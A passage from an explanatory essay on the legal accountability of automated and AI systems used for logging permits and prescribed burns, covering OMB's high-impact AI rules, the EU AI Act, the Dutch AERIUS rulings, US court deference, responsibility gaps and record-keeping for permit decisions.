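The court in the Niobrara case also faulted the Park Service for not comparing the environmental effects of its three management options. The Park Service's reason was that all three had the same goals, but the court said that the same goals don't guarantee the same effects and that an inexperienced council would act more slowly. A forest agency that replaces officials with a program could make the same mistake by assuming that the forest won't be affected because the felling rules stay the same.

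### The high-impact test

US federal agencies must also follow the AI rules set by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or memorandum M-25-21, classifies a system as high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, access to critical government services, human health and safety, and strategic assets such as high-value property.

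The memorandum still appears to be in force. The White House's list of OMB memoranda included it in July 2026 and showed no replacement. The Department of Homeland Security has since adopted the memorandum's definition of high-impact AI in a revised policy, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*.

A system can still fall into the category when an official signs off on the decision, because OMB's test can apply with or without human oversight. The test depends on how much the decision relies on the system's output. If a ranger relies mainly on a model's forecast to decide whether to light a burn near a town, the model would probably qualify because of the danger to people. It's doubtful that a model predicting disturbance to eagles would qualify, since wildlife isn't on the list. A lawyer could argue that a logging permit is a critical government service, or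 that old forest is a strategic asset, but neither reading is obvious.

OMB also lists 15 groups of AI uses that it presumes to be high-impact when the output is a principal basis for a decision. Logging and prescribed burning aren't among them, but the list includes moving vehicles or aircraft in ways that could seriously injure people, which could cover drones that light fires by themselves.

The definition of AI in M-25-21 leaves a larger gap, because it excludes systems whose behaviour people define entirely through rules. Software like Estonia's permit program would not be covered. Neither, probably, would BehavePlus, which the Las Dispensas planners used, since it calculates fire spread from equations that people wrote. Yet a decision tree with five questions would be covered if a program had learned it from past fires, because OMB considers no system too simple to count as AI. An agency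 that cares about the harm would do better to apply the same checks to any program that decides cases.

### What approval requires

OMB sets seven minimum practices for a high-impact system. The agency must test the system under realistic conditions before using it. It must write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data quality, likely effects and costs. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. It must also offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, and let users and the public comment.

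If a vendor won't share its code or data, the agency can test the system by giving it cases and checking its answers. A permit office could submit 200 old felling notices for which site visits have already shown whether there was a nest. This would show how often the system is wrong, though not why.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a required practice in writing if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must certify each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Pilots limited in size and length are also exempt, although the agency must still follow the practices where practicable. This exemption suits an AI office assistant better than AI used for burns, because a fire can destroy a town even in a pilot limited to three burns.

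Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt the practices, and they must stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply. But a landowner can't sue to enforce the practices, since OMB states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public. Enforcement depends mostly on OMB, auditors and the agencies themselves.

The tax service's inspector general audited five high-impact AI systems that help choose which tax returns to examine, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). Two had no documented impact assessment, and four had no records of data-quality testing. Staff said they had checked the data, and they may have, but a court or an auditor can't verify a check that wasn't recorded.

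### How Agriculture and Interior classify their systems

The Department of the Interior's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Case Inventory* lists no high-impact AI. The department includes the National Park Service and other agencies that light prescribed burns. The listing may be correct if the department's models only inform managers who have plenty of other evidence, but it would be wrong if managers routinely approve whatever a model recommends, which an inventory can't show. The Department of the Interior (2025) did make its chief AI officer responsible for setting up a process to identify high-impact uses, with an independent review before anyone accepts the risk.

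The Department of Agriculture (USDA), which includes the Forest Service, reports 162 AI systems, four of them high-impact. These figures come from *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent reconstruction of OMB's data for 2025. The totals don't show how the department classifies a particular fire or forest model, so anyone challenging a decision should look up that model's entry in USDA's own list, the *Super Intelligence Inventory*, last updated in January 2026.

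The Forest Service has long reported planning software as AI. *GAO Report on Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a post on a forest-policy blog, reproduces older inventory entries that include the Ecosystem Management Decision Support System. Staff use this system to analyse landscapes and plan work on them, and can combine logical rules with probability models and weighted criteria. Because the same tool could provide background for one plan and largely determine another, OMB's test depends on how the software is used.

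The Department of Agriculture may not have classified all its AI uses properly. Its inspector general found that the department had put adopting AI ahead of governance and security (USDA OIG, 2026). The inspector general recommended department-wide controls to ensure that staff assess high-impact uses as OMB requires, and a process for continually updating the inventory.

Government agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). They classed 445 as high-impact. Only 16 of those had an established way to appeal, and agencies gave no answer for 317. Some of the agencies that gave no answer may well have an appeal process, but a person refused a permit can't use one the agency hasn't disclosed.

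Agencies can also interpret the classification in their own favor. OMB presumes that AI used to screen job applicants is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for the decision. But according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the federal personnel agency has advised that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably isn't high-impact. A forest agency could likewise describe a burn model as "support" and skip the seven practices. It should have to show how often managers depart from the model before it uses that label.

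Misclassifying a system can also keep its use from being reported. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) doesn't require agencies to list every use of ordinary commercial software separately, but they must list each high-impact use. If an agency buys a common product and wrongly decides that it isn't high-impact, the public may never learn that the product influenced a burn.

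### Forestry permits under EU law

The European Union's AI Act doesn't list forestry permits among its high-risk uses. The list, in Annex III, covers areas such as education, employment, policing, migration, the courts and essential services. The closest entry covers systems that dispatch firefighters or decide which emergencies they should reach first. Software that sends crews to a wildfire could therefore be high-risk, but software that chooses the day for a prescribed burn probably isn't.

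The European Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only in areas the annex already covers, so including logging permits would probably take new legislation. The Act's definition of AI also leaves out systems that only carry out rules written by people. The Estonian and Swedish programs would therefore remain outside the Act even if Annex III mentioned forests.

An individual landowner may get more help from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. An owner whose application failed because of a risk score could try the same argument, even if an official signed the refusal.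 A forest company couldn't, because the regulation protects only living people. It would also be little help to a neighbour worried about a nest, since the permit isn't a decision about her.

### Publishing the choices inside the software

Dutch judges have gone further than any of these rules in requiring an agency to open its model to objectors. The case concerned AERIUS, a program that calculates how much nitrogen from a farm, road or factory will settle on protected natural areas. Nitrogen acts as a fertiliser, and too much of it lets grasses crowd out the plants of heaths and bogs. Under a national programme that began in 2015, authorities used the results to decide whether a project needed a permit and whether the protected area could take the nitrogen it would add.

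Environmental groups challenged livestock farm permits that relied on the Dutch nitrogen programme. On 17 May 2017, the Council of State, the Netherlands' highest general administrative court, warned that AERIUS, the programme's software for calculating nitrogen deposition, could be a black box to the people affected. AERIUS applies formulas and doesn't learn from past cases, but an objector who couldn't see its assumptions had no way to dispute the result. The court required the responsible ministers to publish the choices, data and assumptions in full, in good time and on their own initiative.

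For a program that screens planned logging, the agency would publish how old a nest record can be before the program ignores it and how far from the cut the program searches. It should also publish what the program leaves out. A birdwatcher could then point out that a ten-year-old record of an eagle's nest may still be relevant because eagles return to the same nests. The Swedish Forest Agency, by contrast, didn't share its program's reports with the company that had given notice of logging.

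The duty to explain a decision is harder to meet when an agency uses machine learning. The agency could publish the millions of numbers inside a model without giving anyone a reason they could challenge. It would be more useful to publish what the model learned to predict, which past cases it learned from, how often it fails on each type of site, and who chose the score above which a person examines the case. A landowner still wouldn't know exactly why her stand of trees scored 0.7, but she could show that the model had never learned from a stand like hers.

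In 2019, the Dutch Council of State ruled that authorities couldn't use the nitrogen programme as a basis for permits. The authorities had counted on benefits from future conservation work before those benefits were certain, which EU law doesn't allow. The American planners who used FORPLAN took a similar risk when they allowed logging based on thinning that Congress hadn't yet funded. In both cases, people needed to see the assumption to dispute it, and checking the calculation wouldn't have helped.

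### How US courts judge Forest Service models

American courts defer more to agencies. In *Lands Council v. McNair* (2008), an environmental group tried to stop the selective logging of 3,829 acres in the Idaho Panhandle National Forests. It argued, among other things, that the Forest Service hadn't shown through fieldwork that the project would leave enough habitat for the flammulated owl, a small owl that lives in old pine forests.

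An enlarged panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for the Forest Service, overruling the court's decision three years earlier to require field tests of the agency's predictions. The judges said they shouldn't act as a panel of scientists who choose among studies and tell the agency how to test its theories. They let the Forest Service use the amount of suitable habitat as a stand-in for the number of owls. The agency still had to say what habitat the species needed and explain how it had measured that habitat.

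Under this standard, a court steps in if the agency ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to be a difference of expert opinion. An agency doesn't need a perfect model, but it does need to be able to explain its method, which could be a problem if the method belongs to a vendor. An agency that has tested a black box on 500 surveyed sites might satisfy a judge with the results, but it would have little evidence to offer if it had only the vendor's assurance.

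An agency must also disclose its model's limits. In *Lands Council v. Powell* (2004), the same appeals court faulted the Forest Service for relying on a model of how logging would affect streams. The agency knew the model had shortcomings but didn't disclose them until opponents filed an administrative appeal. The court said an environmental review must disclose such limits from the start. This duty is much narrower than the Dutch one, because the agency can withhold many of its choices until somebody sues.

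In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a railway in Utah, the US Supreme Court further strengthened deference by telling judges to defer substantially to agencies on the scope and detail of environmental reviews. Such deference is reasonable because judges generally lack expertise in ecology and a lawsuit can delay an urgent burn for years. But it assumes that the agency's experts weighed the evidence. If they only passed along a program's output, the reason for deferring to them is much weaker, and a challenger needs the agency's records to find out whether that happened.

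### Environmental reviews drafted by AI

Language models raise a further problem for judges, because they can write the explanation as well as the recommendation. In April 2025, President Trump directed federal agencies to make maximum use of technology in environmental reviews and permits. No court seems to have ruled on an AI-drafted review yet, and there don't seem to be reliable counts of errors in such drafts.

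Other government reports have cited sources that don't exist, and land-management documents could too. In May 2025, the news site NOTUS found that at least seven studies cited in a White House commission's report on children's health didn't exist. Journalists suspected a language model, but the White House blamed formatting and didn't confirm how the errors arose. That October, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for an Australian government report containing invented references. It had used a language model for some of the work.

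An environmental review with invented studies would break the law whether a person or an AI wrote it. Since 2023, the National Environmental Policy Act has required agencies to ensure the professional and scientific integrity of their reviews and to use reliable data. It also lets a company draft the review of its own project, as long as the agency evaluates the document independently and takes responsibility for its contents. The same rule would work well for a draft by a language model. In April 2026 the Department of Agriculture merged seven sets of environmental-review rules into one and cut their length by 66 percent, according to the Forest Service, but the department can't remove these duties because Congress wrote them into the Act.

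If a draft review cites 300 studies and a clerk needs four minutes to confirm that each exists, this check takes 20 hours. A biologist might need half an hour per study to find out whether it supports the sentence that cites it, for a total of 150 hours. An agency could confirm that every source exists and then read the ones its main conclusions depend on.

Neither check would find what the draft omits. A language model could write a fluent chapter on owls from reviews of similar forests and leave out the rare salamander that lives only in this forest. The reviewer should therefore list the issues she expects before reading the draft, for the same reason she should give a provisional answer before seeing a recommendation.

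### Dividing the responsibility

Suppose logging under a permit destroys an eagle's nest. A biologist had reported the nest in April, but by August the office that keeps the wildlife register still hadn't entered it. The vendor's latest update had made the model less sensitive to old sightings. The official who signed the permit had 24 minutes to review the file and saw a map with no nest marked. The register office, the vendor and the official all contributed to the loss, and each can truthfully blame someone else.

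An agency can prevent some of this by settling the division before it starts using the system:

| Who | Should answer for | Shouldn't take the blame for |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | The decision, the choice of system, the time reviewers get | Nothing that it can pass to an outsider, though it may recover money from the vendor |
| Signing official | What she checked, and any doubts she kept quiet about | Faults that she had no way to see |
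| Data owner | Errors, gaps and delays in the records | Uses that it had warned against |
| Vendor | Known faults, undisclosed changes and broken promises about performance | The level of risk that the agency chose to accept |

The agency's row comes first because people outside the agency can't investigate what the other rows cover. A neighbour should be able to complain without first working out whether the register or the model omitted the nest. The Estonian Supreme Court took the same approach in the Päraküla case, holding the authority responsible for its system's decisions.

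How fault is divided between an agency and a data owner depends on what each told the other. ExecutiveGov reports that the tax service, on its internal page for the database behind its AI systems, advises staff not to use the database in place of the original sources for operational decisions. If the keeper of a nest map gives a similar warning and a permit office ignores it, most of the fault lies with the office.

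An agency usually holds a vendor accountable through its contract. GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* reports that, for language models, OMB requires agencies to obtain documents describing the training process, the measures against risk and the test scores, along with user guides and a way to report problems. A forest agency should also insist on notice before every update, because an updated model may behave differently from the version that passed its tests.

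### Whether learning systems leave a gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that this kind of division can fail with machines that learn. He reasoned that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it will behave and can control it. The maker of an ordinary machine meets those conditions, and so does an operator who follows the manual. But a machine that keeps learning can develop behaviour that neither could predict, even in principle. Blaming either would then be unfair, and the machine can't take the blame itself. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

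His argument doesn't apply to fixed rules, because the people who write them can work out the result for any case. It applies only partly to a model that stops learning before the agency uses it. Nobody can predict such a model's output for every stand, but the agency can test it on known cases and keep it unchanged until the next test. The argument is strongest for a model that updates itself every night from new data, which is a good reason not to let such a model issue permits.

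The obvious reply is that an institution chose to use the machine and can answer for that choice. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that the technology doesn't make a gap in responsibility inevitable, because people decide how to design these systems and who is responsible for them. The law already makes people pay for harm they didn't foresee, as with strict liability for controlled burns that escape. An agency can likewise compensate a landowner for a model's mistake even if it didn't predict the mistake.

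This reply is right about consequences but leaves part of Matthias's problem unsolved. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci separate blameworthiness from the duty to explain, privately and to the public, and from the duty to prevent harm. An agency can accept the consequences of an error that was nobody's fault, and it can explain why it bought the model and how it tested it. But if the model is a black box, the agency still can't explain why the model classified this nest as safe. Bovens's definition of accountability requires an explanation as well as possible consequences, so paying compensation meets only part of it.

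Sometimes nobody can hold the institution to account. The Swedish appeal court found that the society had no decision to appeal, and US law blocks many claims over escaped federal burns. Legislatures made those rules, and similar obstacles would exist if people did all the work by hand. Legislatures can close most of the accountability gap by giving affected people a decision to challenge and a body that must hear them. Only the lack of an explanation comes from the technology itself, and an agency can avoid that by using a system it understands.

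### The person nearest the mistake

In practice, one employee may end up with too much of the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame despite having had little control. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

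One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel led the operators to think the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Official accounts gave much of the blame to the operators.

Putting a person "in the loop" can make her easier to blame without making her better able to prevent the mistake. The lookout at Las Dispensas, whose humidity meter may have read far too high, was in that position, as would be an official whose nest map wrongly showed no nests. An agency worried about its reputation may even want a person in the loop partly because she can be blamed.

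The warning shouldn't excuse every official who signs a permit. One who had a recent survey on her desk and didn't open it did have control. To judge whether an official had control, an investigator needs to know what she could see, how long she had and whether her manager would have accepted a refusal. The investigator also needs the name of the senior person who approved the system, because otherwise the file names only the official who signed the permit.

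### A record for one logging permit

US agencies already have some duty to keep this information. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, whether AI output is a federal record depends on how the agency uses it. Output is more likely to be a record if staff rely on it in a decision, share it with colleagues or store it in an agency system. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that use for "personal convenience" is exempt. A ranger needn't keep a chatbot's explanation of a term, but she should keep its advice on whether to approve a harvest if she follows it.

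The guidance leaves some gaps that a permit office would need to fill. Agencies may destroy some intermediate records once they have created the next version. If an office treated the system's recommendation as a draft of the permit, it could delete the only evidence that the reviewer had changed the recommendation. Material that stays on a vendor's platform, or a commercial model that the agency hasn't significantly modified, may not count as an agency record. The contract with the vendor should therefore give the agency a copy of every input and output, and access to the old version of the model for as long as a dispute could last.

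Here is what a complete record might contain for an invented application to clear-cut 4.2 hectares of spruce, received on 3 August 2026:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data version | Stand register and nest map as of 3 August 2026. Last nest survey: May 2021, northern half only |
| Model version | Nest-disturbance model 3.2, in use since 1 June 2026. Name of the director who approved it, and the date of its last test |
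| Recommendation | Approve. Estimated chance of disturbing a nest: 4 percent |
| Reviewer | Name, post and legal authority. Provisional answer before seeing the recommendation: "Wait, nobody has surveyed the southern half." Time spent: 50 minutes, plus a site visit |
| Reasons | The visit on 12 August found an occupied eagle's nest 80 metres from the southern edge. The permit covers only the northern 2.5 hectares, with no felling from 1 March to 31 August |
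| Notice | Application published on 4 August, with ten days for comments. A neighbour reported an eagle on 9 August, and the decision answers her |
| Route of appeal | Decision sent to the owner and the neighbour on 18 August. Either may go to the administrative court by 17 September. Felling may start on 18 September |

The record would let an auditor see where the error came from. The model estimated a low risk because the map had no nest on it, so the agency needs a new survey more than a new model. The auditor could also run version 3.2 on the saved data and check that it still gives 4 percent. Rerunning may not work with a language model, which can answer the same question differently each time, so the office would have to save the full instructions and the full answer.

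The owner can see which part of her application failed and why. She might reply that the nest is farther away than the official measured, or that a smaller buffer would be enough. The neighbour can see that her report affected the decision, and has time to go to court before the felling starts. The published copy should leave out the nest's exact location, to protect it from egg collectors, but a judge should get the full version.

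The office should keep the record for longer than the appeal period. Estonia's Supreme Court ruled on the Päraküla notices about 28 months after the Board registered them. If the Board had deleted its data after a year, nobody could have reconstructed what the program had checked.

If the software approves a notice without anyone looking at it, the "Reviewer" entry should read "none", followed by the name of the official who decided that such cases didn't need a reviewer.
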